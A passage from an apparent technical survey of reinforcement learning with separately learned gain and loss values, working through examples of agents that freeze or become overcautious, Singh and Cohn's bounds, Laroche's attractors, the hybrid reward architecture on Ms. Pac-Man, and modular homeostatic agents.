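### Singh and Cohn's bounds, and what losses do to them

Singh and Cohn wanted an upper bound and a lower bound on the value of doing several tasks at once, given the optimal values of the separate tasks. Their upper bound is the sum of the separate values. Their lower bound is the largest of them:

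> max_i V\*_i(s_i) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ V\*_1(s_1) + V\*_2(s_2) + … + V\*_N(s_N)

Here V\*(s) is the value of the combined state under optimal play and V\*_i(s_i) is the optimal value of task i alone. The lower bound holds because the task with the largest value can always choose its own best action, while the other tasks take whatever actions remain possible. That task earns its full value, and the others add at least zero because Singh and Cohn assume that no payoff is negative.

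They used the bounds to speed up planning. Their algorithm starts every combined state with these two bounds and repeatedly tightens them by looking one step ahead. Whenever the upper bound for one action falls below the lower bound for another, it discards the first action for good. With enough time, it converges to the optimal policy. If the agent has to act before then, it picks the action with the highest lower bound.

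Singh and Cohn tested their merging algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with food, worth 1 each time the agent finds it, and a predator that moves one step for every two of the agent's. Each task alone has 625 states, and the combination has 15,625. Planning directly in the combined problem took roughly a million updates. The merging algorithm, starting from solutions to the separate tasks, reached the optimum with a fifth to a quarter as many. Singh and Cohn also tried a greedy rule that adds up the two tasks' values and picks the action with the largest total, as an arbitrator does with separately greedy learners. The rule needed no further planning, but its average reward was well below the optimum. Because the tasks were finding food and avoiding harm, this is an early measurement of how much reward is lost by acting on the sum, although in one small simulated world.

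The upper bound still holds when payoffs include both gains and losses, since its proof doesn't depend on the sign of a payoff, but the lower bound fails. At the hive, the optimal value is 10 for the honey task and 0 for the stings task, so the lower bound would be 10, but the best the badger can do is 2. If the badger acts optimally for the honey task, the stings task contributes −8, which violates the proof's assumption that the other tasks' contributions cannot be negative. Laroche and colleagues list positive rewards among the strong assumptions of Singh and Cohn's method.

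A false lower bound does more damage in this algorithm than a loose one, because the algorithm never reconsiders an action it has discarded. For example, the badger chooses between the hive and a bush with berries worth 3. If the algorithm uses a false lower bound of 10 for the hive, walking there appears to be worth at least 9. The bush is worth at most 3, so the algorithm discards it. When it later looks one step ahead from the hive and finds that the hive is worth only 2, it has already discarded the better choice.

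Half of the original argument can be saved by letting the loss learner choose. The policy with the smallest loss may also collect some gains, and gains are never negative, so its total is at least −L(s), where L(s) is the smallest loss value in state s. If G(s) is the largest gain value there, the restated bounds are

> −L(s) ≤ V\*(s) ≤ G(s) − L(s)

At the hive, the bounds are 0 and 10, and the true value is 2. The gap between the bounds is always G(s), so they are loosest where there is most to gain. They are still enough to prevent the mistake with the berries. The walk's value is at first bounded between 0 and 9, a range too wide to rule out either action, so the algorithm keeps both. Looking one step ahead from the hive replaces both bounds with 2, which makes the walk worth exactly 1.8, so the algorithm correctly discards it.

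Evaluating each learner's greedy policy on the whole reward gives a sharper lower bound. The honey policy is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and the policy of leaving is worth 0, so the hive is worth at least 2, which is also its exact value. Separately greedy learners cannot compute this bound, because the 8 is the loss under the gain learner's policy, a quantity the loss learner never estimates. The bound requires evaluating each policy on both kinds of reward.

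Singh and Cohn avoided negative payoffs in their own example by rewarding the agent with 0.5 for every step on which it avoided the predator, instead of penalizing it for being caught. The badger's stings can be recoded in the same way, with a reward of 8 for every step without stings and 0 for a step with them. All payoffs are then at least zero, and the original lower bound is valid again. With γ = 0.9, a sting-free future is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80, so the lower bound at the hive is the larger of 10 and 80. Subtracting 80 to return to the original scale leaves 0, the same as −L(s). In tasks that end, the rewards have to continue after the last step, because otherwise the agent would lose every reward it could have collected by not finishing.

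## How the error makes an agent wait forever or walk into harm

Russell and Zimdars state that separately greedy learning leads to suboptimal behaviour overall. That could mean a slightly longer route or an agent that never does anything useful again. Two small tasks show the more serious kind of failure. Both use γ = 0.9 and learners that have finished learning, so neither failure comes from lack of experience.

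### A badger that never enters the hive

Suppose the badger at the hive has a third action, waiting, which brings no gain or loss and keeps it there. As before, entering brings honey worth 10 and stings worth 8, and leaving brings nothing.

| Action | Gain value | Loss value | Sum | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |

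The learners give waiting the same values as the walk to the hive, because both actions put the badger at the hive one turn later. The arbitrator picks waiting, then picks it again on the next turn because the values are the same. The badger never gets the honey, so its return is 0 instead of 2.

Waiting also teaches the learners nothing, because each wait only reproduces the estimates they already have.

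The whole 9 comes from the bonus for arriving in a state where the learners disagree. With waiting available, the best sum at the hive is 9, while the learners' separate best values still differ by 10 − 0 = 10, so the disagreement is 10 − 9 = 1. Each wait brings the badger back to the hive and adds a bonus of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Receiving that bonus on every turn forever is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

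For a gain of g and a loss of ℓ, waiting has a sum of γg and entering has a sum of g − ℓ. Waiting therefore wins when γg > g − ℓ, or

> ℓ > (1 − γ) g

The right side is how much one turn's delay lowers the gain learner's value, here 0.1 × 10 = 1. Any sting worse than that stops the badger, because the loss learner scores waiting one more turn as if it avoided the stings altogether.

| Size of the stings | Sum for entering | Sum for waiting | What the badger does | Return it gives up |
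| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9 | Enters | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 9 | Waits | 8.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | Waits | 2 |
| 12 | −2 | 9 | Waits | 0 |

The badger loses the most by freezing when the loss is just above the threshold, because it then gives up honey worth far more than the minor sting it avoids. A more patient agent freezes at smaller losses. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.11 is enough to freeze it.

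Even if the badger can't leave, the gain and loss values for waiting still sum to 9, because the loss value can be based on waiting forever, which also brings no loss.

Waiting can even be the badger's worst option. Suppose it is raining, so each turn of waiting brings a loss of 1, while leaving brings no loss. The gain learner still values waiting at 9. The loss learner's estimate for waiting is 1, because it counts only one turn of rain before the badger leaves. The combined value is 9 − 1 = 8, so the badger stays in the rain and loses 1 on every turn, a discounted total of 10.

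### A loss the agent could have avoided

In the second task, the badger can go left to a bush with berries worth 3, which ends the episode, or slide down a bank on the right that it cannot climb back up. From the bottom, it can leave either past a hive, for a gain of 10 and a loss of 17, or through brambles, for a loss of 6.

| Choice | Gain value | Loss value | Sum | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
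| Left | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Right | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 × (−6) = −5.4 |

The badger goes right. At the bottom of the bank the sums are correct, −7 for the hive and −6 for the brambles, so it takes the brambles and loses 6. It made the best choice available there, but it could have had the berries with no loss.

The badger goes down the bank because of honey it never collects. The gain learner's value includes the honey in full, but the loss learner's value leaves out the bees because the brambles hurt less. Raising the loss at the hive from 17 to 1,700 would change nothing, since the loss learner's value for going right would still be 5.4.

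Lowering γ below 0.75 would make the badger choose the berries in this layout, because 4γ would then be less than 3. But that works only because the berries are one move closer. If they also took two moves to reach, the badger would compare 4γ with 3γ and go right at every γ above zero.

Hunt and colleagues tested trained agents on a milder version of this problem in simulation, using tasks they called "tricky". The agent was a point moving on a plane, starting in the centre, and it had already learned two tasks. A green square gave a reward of 1 in one task, a red square gave 1 in the other, and a yellow square gave 0.75 in both. The combined task counted each reward at half, so green or red alone was worth 0.5 and yellow was worth 0.75. Both learned policies tended to move left and down from the centre, towards green and red, so the average of their values favoured those directions too.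 Agents acting on that average performed poorly across five training runs. With the learned correction for disagreement, the agent went to the yellow square.

The same pattern appeared with a five-jointed arm, a jumping ball and a simulated ant. These tasks had no losses, so the agents only missed part of the reward. An agent with a loss learner can end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Attractors

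Laroche and colleagues gave the freezing failure a general theory. They call a state an attractor if, in the notation for gains and losses,

> max_a [G(s, a) − L(s, a)] < γ [max_a G(s, a) − min_a L(s, a)]

The left side is the highest sum among the actions other than staying put. The right side is the sum for staying put, which brings no reward and is valued as if each learner's own best action would be taken on the next turn. At the hive, the left side is 2 and the right side is 9. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state is an attractor exactly when an agent acting on the sum would stay there if it could.

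The proof adds a staying action to a state whose values are already fixed. This is harmless for a gain learner, which never benefits from delay. A loss learner can benefit, so its values have to be calculated with staying allowed. In the hive example without the option to leave, a badger that must enter has a smallest loss of 8, so the condition 2 < 0.9 × (10 − 8) = 1.8 is false. If the badger can also wait, its smallest loss falls to 0 and the condition becomes 2 < 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9, which is true.

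An attractor can exist without a staying action. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent that keeps moving among a set of similar states and never finishes anything. They call an attractor unstable if the agent has no way to remain in it. The bottom of the bank is an unstable attractor, because its best sum is −6, which is less than the right side of the condition, 0.9 × (10 − 6) = 3.6. The badger goes there because of its inflated value and then has to take one of the two bad exits.

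The theory covers any number of learners, even if they all predict gains. In the simplest example, an agent can collect r₁, collect r₂ or stay, and collecting either reward ends the episode. The learners' values for staying add up to γ(r₁ + r₂). With rewards of 10 and 2 and γ = 0.9, that sum is 10.8, which is more than the 10 from collecting the larger reward, so the agent never collects it.

*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a design with separate values for non-negative and negative rewards, and it credits the 2017 analysis with formalising the problem.

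### Why acting at random does not help

Laroche and colleagues compare the frozen agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical puzzle that is equally hungry and thirsty, cannot choose between food and water, and dies. A coin toss would save the donkey by breaking the tie, but it would not help the badger, because waiting scores 9 and entering scores only 2.

Occasional random actions end the waiting only by chance. If the badger picks one of its three actions at random on one turn in ten, it stops waiting about once in 15 turns, and half of those times it walks away from the honey. Its expected return is about 0.42, compared with 2 for entering at once. The random actions also don't correct the learners' values, which are already accurate for the futures the learners assume.

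Random moves can be even less useful when the agent has to travel. In Laroche and colleagues' example, an agent stands against a wall to the south, with three fruits two moves away, one each to the north, east and west. Each fruit is worth 1 and has its own learner. Stepping towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two.

| Move | Sum | With γ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North, east or west | γ + 2γ³ | 2.358 |
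| South, into the wall | 3γ² | 2.430 |

Bumping into the wall has the highest summed value whenever γ is above 0.5, so the agent does it forever. Collecting the three fruits one after another would give a return of about 1.88.

Suppose a random move takes the agent one step north, so that the northern fruit is only one move away. Eating it has a summed value of 1 + 2γ⁴, about 2.31. Stepping back to the wall has a summed value of 3γ² = 2.43, because every fruit is again two moves away from there. The agent therefore steps back instead of eating the fruit, and it does so at any γ above about 0.71.

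Hunt and colleagues saw a similar failure in agents designed to choose actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. On an 8-by-8 grid, they combined a task that rewarded going left with one that rewarded going right. The agent that used the average of the two tasks' exact values did not commit to either direction and performed poorly.

### Two conditions that rule attractors out

Laroche and colleagues call a learner progressive if, in every state, every action is at least as good for it as losing one turn and then taking its best action:

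> Q_j(s, a) ≥ γ max_b Q_j(s, b)

Here Q_j is learner j's value, with losses counted as negative. If all the learners are progressive, there are no attractors. Summing the inequality over the learners gives the total value of an action on the left and of staying put on the right, so no action has a lower total value than staying put.

Their example is resource scheduling. Suppose a machine has two jobs, each worth 10 and each one turn from completion. Working on the first job leaves the second unchanged, so the second job's learner loses only one turn. The learners' values sum to 10 + 9 = 19 for working and 0.9 × 20 = 18 for idling, so the machine works. The condition guarantees that the agent keeps making progress, but not that it does the jobs in a good order.

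Most tasks don't meet this condition, as Laroche and colleagues acknowledge. In navigation, walking away from a goal is worse than standing still. For the northern fruit, a step east is worth γ³ = 0.729 and a lost turn is worth γ² = 0.81. The condition also fails when an action, such as leaving the hive, can end the episode before the agent has reached all its goals.

Their other guarantee is for tasks in which the agent moves around. A state cannot be an attractor if

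- the agent can undo any action it takes there with one more action,
- no action there brings a negative reward, and
- γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions.

They prove this for tasks without chance events and say that a more general result holds with them. The proof compares staying put with one particular action:

1. Group the learners by their favourite action. Let T be the total value of the group with the largest total, and let R be the total value of all the other learners.
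2. If the agent takes the favourite action of the largest group, that group gets its full value, T. Every other learner can assume that the agent will undo the move and then do what that learner wanted. This costs two turns, so the learner keeps at least γ² of its value. The sum for the action is at least T + γ²R.
3. The sum for staying put is γ(T + R). The action is at least as good if T + γ²R ≥ γT + γR, which simplifies to T ≥ γR.
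4. There are n − 1 other groups and none has a total above T, so R is at most (n − 1)T. If γ is at most 1/(n − 1), then γR is at most T.

When an agent can move in four directions, the discount factor γ must not exceed one third if the agent is to be sure of not freezing between gains. This limit cannot be any higher. If there is a fruit two moves away in each direction, moving has a sum of γ + 3γ³ and staying has a sum of 4γ², which is larger when γ is between one third and 1. With only two directions the limit is 1, so an agent in a corridor never freezes between gains for any γ below 1.

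A γ of one third makes an agent very short-sighted: a fruit five moves away is worth 1/81 of a fruit one move away. This avoids the error mostly by giving little weight to the later steps where the error arises. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses the average of two optimal values over a fixed number of steps and finds that the error grows with the number of steps.

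Attractors also affect trained agents with a higher γ. On a 5-by-5 grid with five fruits, Laroche and colleagues found that agents following the summed values tended to do much worse as γ approached 1. In their Pac-Boy maze with γ = 0.9, the player went to the centre and stayed there until a ghost came close.

### Neither condition protects an agent with a loss learner

A loss learner can be progressive only if the agent can never incur a loss. With losses written as positive sizes, the condition is L(s, a) ≤ γ min_b L(s, b) for every action a. For the action with the smallest loss value, this means the value is at most γ times itself. Since γ = 0.9 and loss values cannot be negative, the smallest value must be zero, and the condition then requires every other action's value to be zero too.

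The limit on γ does not help either, because its guarantee assumes non-negative rewards and reversible moves. The hive involves losses, and the badger cannot undo entering it, though losses alone are enough to break the guarantee.

Suppose the badger is in a clearing on a narrow path and can only go forward or back. One step forward takes it into a patch of nettles, for a loss of 2, and a second takes it to honey worth 10. It can step back out of the nettles, and behind the clearing is a quiet stretch of path from which it can return. With two actions and no nettles, the guarantee would allow any γ.

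With γ = 0.9, going forward from the clearing has a gain value of 9 and a loss value of 2, for a sum of 7, its true value. Going back has a gain value of 0.729 × 10 = 7.29, calculated as if the badger will then turn round and reach the honey on its fourth move. Its loss value is 0, calculated as if the badger will never cross the nettles. The sum is 7.29, so the badger goes back. From the quiet stretch, moving to the clearing has a sum of 8.1, so the badger moves there and then goes back again. It repeats this forever and gets a return of 0 instead of 7.

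Step 2 of the proof fails because it assumes the badger can undo its move, but stepping back out of the nettles does not undo the sting.

Lowering γ changes which losses make the badger pace, but it never eliminates the pacing. The badger paces when the loss at the nettles is above 10γ − 10γ³, and the honey is worth fetching when the loss is below 10γ. For every γ between 0 and 1, the first value is lower than the second, so some losses meet both conditions. At γ = 1/3, these losses run from about 2.96 to 3.33.

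Recoding the losses as rewards for avoiding them, as Singh and Cohn did, satisfies the guarantee's assumptions, but the badger goes on pacing. If every step without nettles earns 2, the recoding adds the same 20 to the sum for every action, so the badger's choices don't change. The guarantee now rules out attractors in the clearing, but its definition of an attractor still gives staying put for a turn a reward of 0, whereas actually waiting for a turn now earns 2. It therefore rules out only a preference for idle turns that hurt as much as the nettles.

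## Hybrid reward architectures: accepting an inexact sum to learn faster

Some engineers use the sum of separately learned values to choose an agent's actions, even though they know the resulting policy will generally not be optimal. Van Seijen and colleagues did this in their 2017 hybrid reward architecture, a neural network that learns a set of action values for each part of the reward and selects actions using the total. They wanted a good policy that an agent could learn quickly.

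### How the architecture works

1. The designer splits the reward into parts that add up to the whole at every step. In a game, each object can have its own part, so that eating one particular pellet pays points into that pellet's part and nothing into the others.
2. One network reads the state. All the parts can share its lower layers, but each part has its own head, a group of outputs with one value for each action.
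3. A last layer, whose weights stay fixed at 1, adds up the heads' values for each action. This layer does the arbitrator's job, and the agent takes the action with the largest total.
4. After each step, every head corrects its estimate using its own part of the reward.

For the last stage, van Seijen and colleagues tried two training targets, the numbers that each estimate moves towards. Here r_k is head k's part of the reward.

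> Separately greedy: r_k + γ max_b Q_k(s′, b)
>
> Random-policy: r_k + γ × (the average of Q_k(s′, b) over all actions b)

Suppose a move brings no reward and leads to a state with two actions. One head values those actions at 4 and 0, and the other values them at 0 and 3. With γ = 0.9, the separately greedy targets use each head's highest value and add up to 0.9 × (4 + 3) = 6.3. A single learner's target would be 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because neither action is worth more than 4 in total. The random-policy targets use each head's average value and add up to 0.9 × (2 + 1.5) = 3.15.

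The random-policy total is the correct value of making this move and then acting at random forever. The agent doesn't act at random, so the total is the wrong value for the policy the agent follows.

Neither target depends on which action the arbitrator picks next, so every head can learn from the same experience, whatever policy produced it. Van Seijen and colleagues took this idea from Horde, a 2011 design by Richard Sutton and colleagues in which many learners predict different quantities in parallel.

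### Why they gave up the optimal policy

Van Seijen and colleagues call a training target "consistent" if always choosing the action with the highest value under that target gives an optimal policy. They call it "semi-consistent" if this gives a good but not optimal policy. The optimal values Q\* are a consistent target, but that doesn't help if the network cannot learn them.

The year before, *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2016) had given an example in which Q\* is very hard to learn. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid must collect all the fruit as fast as possible, and the fruit is in different places each time. Finding the fastest order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which has no known efficient general method. A neural network normally handles a huge number of states by finding a compact summary of them, but no compact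 summary is likely to capture the exact solution to this problem. Extra rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged don't help, because the robot still has to solve the same problem.

With five fruits, this task has 10¹² states. As in Pac-Boy, using one learner per fruit shrinks the problem, here to five sets of 10⁴ states.

This saving depends on each learner making a wrong assumption about the robot's future policy. A learner that assumes the robot will head straight for that learner's fruit, or will move at random, needs only the positions of the robot and that fruit as input. If it had to predict the arbitrator's choices, it would also need information about all the other fruits, because they influence those choices.

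Van Seijen and colleagues argue that splitting the reward into even two or three parts can help a lot, because each feature that a part can ignore divides its number of states by the number of values that feature can take. Splitting the reward into gains and losses reduces the number of states much less when the gain learner can ignore almost nothing, as in Pac-Boy.

### The fruit experiment

Van Seijen and colleagues first ran experiments on a simpler fruit task. An agent started at a random position on a 10-by-10 grid with ten possible fruit locations, five of which held a fruit. Each fruit gave a reward of 1, and an episode ended when the agent had eaten all five or after 300 steps.

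The hybrid agent had ten heads, one per location. The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), which applies Q-learning to a neural network, with exactly the same layers. The only difference was that the DQN was trained on the error in the total, measured after the summing layer, while the hybrid agent was trained on each head's error, measured before that layer.

The hybrid agent learned clearly better than the DQN. It did best with the random-policy target, while the DQN did best with the usual target, Q\*. The researchers tuned the step size and the discount factor separately for each method. The separately greedy heads could therefore use a low γ, which makes freezing less likely, but they still came second.

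They then gave the hybrid agent more and more help:

- Each head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was there. This improved the hybrid agent, but a DQN with the same trimmed network did worse than before.
- Each head also received the information that its value is zero once its fruit is gone. The remaining input was so simple that a plain table could replace the hidden layer, and performance jumped.
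- Each head learned the value of reaching its location whether or not a fruit was there, so that it could learn from every visit.

A random policy generated all the training data in this experiment, so the results show how well each method learns from given experience, not whether splitting the reward helps an agent find useful experience. The task also had no losses.

### Why values for random moves can guide an agent

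Van Seijen and colleagues report that a target based on the assumption that the agent will act randomly after its next move worked in many navigation tasks. They say that this surprised them.

In a long corridor, a random walker tends to reach nearby places sooner than distant ones, so a fruit's value under random moves is highest next to the fruit, as it is under direct travel. With either set of values, an agent that always moves to the higher value walks straight to the fruit. The random-policy values are much more short-sighted, however. With γ = 0.9, each extra step of distance multiplies the fruit's value by about 0.63 under random moves, compared with 0.9 under direct travel. A fruit five steps further away therefore keeps only about 10% of its value under random moves, compared with 59% under direct travel.

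Random-policy learning also prevents the freezing that separately greedy learning can cause when there are only gains. Let V be the value of a state under random moves. Waiting there for a turn is worth γV. V is the average value of the available actions, so at least one of them is worth V or more, which is larger than γV whenever V is positive. The agent therefore never prefers to wait. At the hive where the badger froze, the random-policy sums are 2 for entering, 0.86 for waiting and 0 for leaving, so the badger correctly enters.

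The agent also cannot pace forever. An agent that acts on the exact values of some policy earns at least as much as that policy would from every state, so if random wandering eventually finds fruit, the agent does too. This guarantee is much weaker when there are losses, because random wandering can then have a negative value.

### Ms. Pac-Man in 2017

The Atari game Ms. Pac-Man was a much harder test. Ms. Pac-Man eats pellets worth 10 points each in a maze while four ghosts chase her. A power pellet turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and she can then eat them for 200 to 1,600 points. If she touches a ghost at any other time, she loses a life. The game does not subtract points for this, so van Seijen and colleagues added a reward of −1,000.

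Every pellet, fruit and ghost had its own part of the reward, but the agent didn't learn about each object from scratch. For every location it discovered, it kept a table of values between 0 and 1, which measured how soon a randomly moving player would get there. To value an object, the agent looked up its value in the table for the object's current location and multiplied it by a weight, 10 for a pellet and −1,000 for a ghost. A ghost's loss value was therefore a random-policy value that ignored where the ghost would move next.

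The agent learned nearly 1,800 of these tables. Each had about 1,000 states, compared with about 10⁷⁷ for the whole screen after the researchers reduced it to object positions.

| Player | Fixed start | Random starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid reward architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier learning algorithm | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| A3C with object positions | 2,423 | 589 |
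| A3C with raw pixels | 2,168 | 626 |

With a fixed start, every game begins the same way, so an agent can succeed by repeating a good sequence of moves. Random starts place the agent in positions from human games. The hybrid agent performed only slightly worse with random starts, so it had not just memorised a route.

The hybrid agent trained on about 150 million frames, while A3C, a standard learning algorithm of the time, trained on 800 million. A3C gained almost nothing from seeing the object positions, so this simplified input can't be the main cause of the hybrid agent's success. But the hybrid agent also had the value of each kind of object, separate tables for each maze, and exploration methods that the researchers designed for it. The experiment can't separate the benefit of splitting the reward from the benefit of this extra knowledge.

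The paper also reports that the agent reached the maximum possible score of 999,990 by recording the moves that got it through a level without dying and repeating them when that level came up again. This works only because the game has a fixed start and the same moves always have the same result.

### Scores since then

Other programs have passed the 2017 score by a wide margin. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reported 243,401 points for MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it. *Agent57* (2020) reported 63,994 for a program that learns many policies with different amounts of exploration. The MuZero paper uses a typical human score of 6,952, while *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists a human world record of 290,090.

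These programs often needed far more training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compared Agent57 with MEME, a successor that learns faster, at several stages of training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) compared three other programs after 200 million frames.

| Program | Training frames | Ms. Pac-Man score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid reward architecture | about 150 million | 25,304 |
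| PPO | 200 million | 7,041 |
| MEME | 200 million | 22,853 |
| Dreamer | 200 million | 24,079 |
| MuZero | 200 million | 51,310 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 29,748 |
| *Learnable Behavior Control* | 1 billion | 31,403 |
| Agent57 | 1 billion | 3,348 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 57,403 |

Test procedures varied across the papers, so small differences in score mean little. After a similar amount of practice, the 2017 agent scored about as well as MEME and Dreamer, but only half as well as MuZero. The newer programs learned many games with one general method and were not given the ghosts' locations.

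### Ghost values that outweighed the last pellets

The hybrid agent reached 25,304 points using more than a plain sum. In an appendix, van Seijen and colleagues describe building it in stages. The first version kept repeating the same bad moves, so they added random values during the first 50 steps of each game. The agent then improved quickly to about 10,000 points, but its scores then began to fall.

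In the games, the agent had trouble finishing levels. When few pellets were left, the ghosts' values outweighed the pellets', and the agent avoided the ghosts instead of eating. The more it learned, the more easily the ghosts deterred it.

Suppose one pellet remains and a ghost is far away. If the player moves towards the pellet, the pellet's location value is 0.5 and the ghost's is 0.02. If she moves away from the pellet, the values are 0.4 and 0.01.

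| | Pellet | Ghost | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the pellet | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | −1,000 × 0.02 = −20 | −15 |
| Away from the pellet | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | −1,000 × 0.01 = −10 | −6 |

The player moves away. If there were 100 pellets in the same place and the ghost were in the same position, the pellet values would be 500 and 400, and she would move towards them. As she eats pellets, the gains shrink but the losses stay the same size.

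The researchers fixed this by rescaling the total of the point-scoring heads to run from 0 to 1, and cut the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10 to match. Suppose the rescaled total is 1 for moving towards the last pellet and 0 for moving away. Subtracting the ghost penalties gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, so the agent eats the pellet. With this change and a bonus for actions it had rarely tried, the agent reached its final score.

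The rescaled total no longer predicts points. In this example, the agent would run the same risk for a pellet worth 10 points as for a banana worth 5,000, because rescaling sets the better move to 1 in both cases. The result still suggests that when an agent has a gain learner and a loss learner, a balance between the two that works early in a task can stop the agent from finishing it.

### A bridge that a cautious agent won't cross

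Random-policy loss values can make an agent too cautious even when gains and losses are on the right scale. Suppose an agent stands in front of a bridge three cells long. It can turn back, which ends the trip with no gain or loss, or step onto the first cell. On each cell it can step forward or step off the side. Stepping off brings a loss of 10 and ends the trip. Three forward steps from the first cell take the agent to the other bank, where it gains 10. With γ = 0.9, entering the bridge and walking straight across is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Nothing pushes the agent off, so it can always avoid falling.

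| Assumption about the later steps | Gain value | Loss value | Sum for entering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each learner's own best actions | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Random actions | 0.9 | 7.4 | −6.5 |
| Best actions for gains, worst for losses | 7.29 | 9 | −1.71 |

Separately greedy learning gets this right, since walking straight across gives both the largest gain and the smallest loss. Under random-policy learning, the agent turns back. To see where −6.5 comes from, start at the far end:

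- On the third cell, a random step brings 10 or −10 with equal probability, so the cell is worth 0.
- On the second cell, a random step leads to the third cell, worth 0, or to a fall, so the cell is worth −5.
- On the first cell, a random step leads to the second cell, worth 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5, or to a fall, so the cell is worth (−4.5 − 10) / 2 = −7.25.
- Entering is worth 0.9 × (−7.25), or about −6.5.

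If this agent started on the first cell, it would walk across without stepping off, because at every cell the sum for stepping forward is higher than −10. Entering would therefore earn it 7.29. The learners' values instead describe an agent that steps off at random.

More learning makes the agent more cautious here, as it did in Ms. Pac-Man. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and the learners update them all at once in each round. The summed value of entering is 0 after the first round, −4.5 after the second and −6.5 from the third on, as the updates carry the losses back along the bridge.

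The agent would enter only if the loss from a fall were less than about 1.2, although the size of that loss shouldn't matter to an agent that never falls. The result also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the agent can step off on either side, two of its three actions are falls, and the sum for entering drops to about −8.1, even though the bridge is no harder to cross.

A similar error occurs when the loss learner assumes the worst later actions. The MaxPain robot controllers use this assumption, and *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning* describes their policy as depending on a weighted combination of reward and pain values. On the bridge, the worst future is stepping off the first cell, a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The gain learner's value is still 7.29, so the sum is −1.71 and the agent turns back.

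Weighting the losses by less than 0.81 would make the sum positive and get the agent across. But that weight would also apply to losses the agent can't avoid. With a weight of 0.8, the agent would accept an immediate loss of 11 for a gain of 10, because 10 − 8.8 is positive.

At the hive, assuming the worst works better than separately greedy learning. Waiting there has a gain value of 9 and a worst-case loss value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the difference is 1.8, its true value. Entering is worth 2, so the badger enters instead of waiting forever. The estimate for waiting is correct because the best action for honey at the hive is also the worst for stings, which is not the case on the bridge.

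Laroche and colleagues also tested random-policy learning in their Pac-Boy maze. With γ = 0.9, the agent rarely ate all the fruit. An agent trained with separately greedy learning froze at γ = 0.9 but was near-optimal at γ = 0.4. The random-policy agent may have left fruit uneaten because it was too cautious about ghosts or because distant fruit had small values, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

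### One learner for each need

Separate learners can also do better than a single learner without being given special knowledge of the task. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an agent that must keep four internal levels, such as its water and blood sugar, close to a target. This self-regulation is called homeostasis.

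The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Every step raised each of its internal levels by the amount of the corresponding resource at its new position and lowered them all by 0.004. The levels began at 0.5, the target for each was 5, and the agent had a single lifetime of 30,000 steps to learn. It could see only the nine cells around it and its own four levels.

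The single learner was a deep Q-network that received one reward for all four needs. The split agent had a network for each need, with a reward based on that need alone, and acted on the sum of the four networks' values. Each network was an ordinary deep Q-network, so the learning was separately greedy. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable weights in total. Dulberg and colleagues chose γ = 0.5 for both agents because it worked best for the single learner.

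The first experiment varied how long the agents explored. Each agent began with random actions and reduced them to 1% over a period that ranged from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner improved as the period grew. The split agent did equally well whatever the period, and even with a period of one step it matched or beat the best single learners.

Dulberg and colleagues hypothesize that disagreement between the networks makes the agent explore. When the water network has the highest values, the agent goes to places where the food network would not have led it, and the food network learns from the trip. If they are right, the conflict that makes the sum inexact also gives the agent useful experience. The low γ probably helps too, since it limits how much an inexact future value can add to the sum.

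Another test fixed one internal level at 20 halfway through the agent's life, far above any value the agent had met before. On average over 50 runs, the split agent kept the other three levels stable, while the single learner's levels were disturbed and did not clearly recover.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because the two agents had different total rewards. For the split agent, each need's "drive" is the square of its distance from the target, and the reward is the fall in that drive. For the single learner, the drive is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four distances. The fixed level, at 15 above its target, always adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to that sum. If another level then moves from 2 away from its target to 1 away, the published formula gives the single learner a reward of about 0.03. Without the fixed level, and with the other needs met, the same improvement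 would earn 3. The split agent's network for that need gets 3 in both cases. So if the formula stayed the same during the test, the single learner lost most of its reward for improving the remaining needs, and part of its failure comes from how the researchers combined the needs into one reward.

The fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. In simulations across a variety of environments, the split agents again explored without outside prompting, coped with changes, and kept their levels stable as the number of needs grew. Its supporting analyses attribute the last two advantages to exploration and to more efficient representations inside the smaller networks. A review, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes these learners as independent until they compete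 to choose the action.

Both studies split the reward by need, so each learner receives gains when its level moves towards the target and losses when it moves away. Each learner can therefore weigh gains against losses within its own need, which a learner that receives only one of them cannot do. These results are good evidence for separate learning in general, but weaker evidence for separating reward from punishment.

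## Q-decomposition: an arbitrator whose choice teaches both learners

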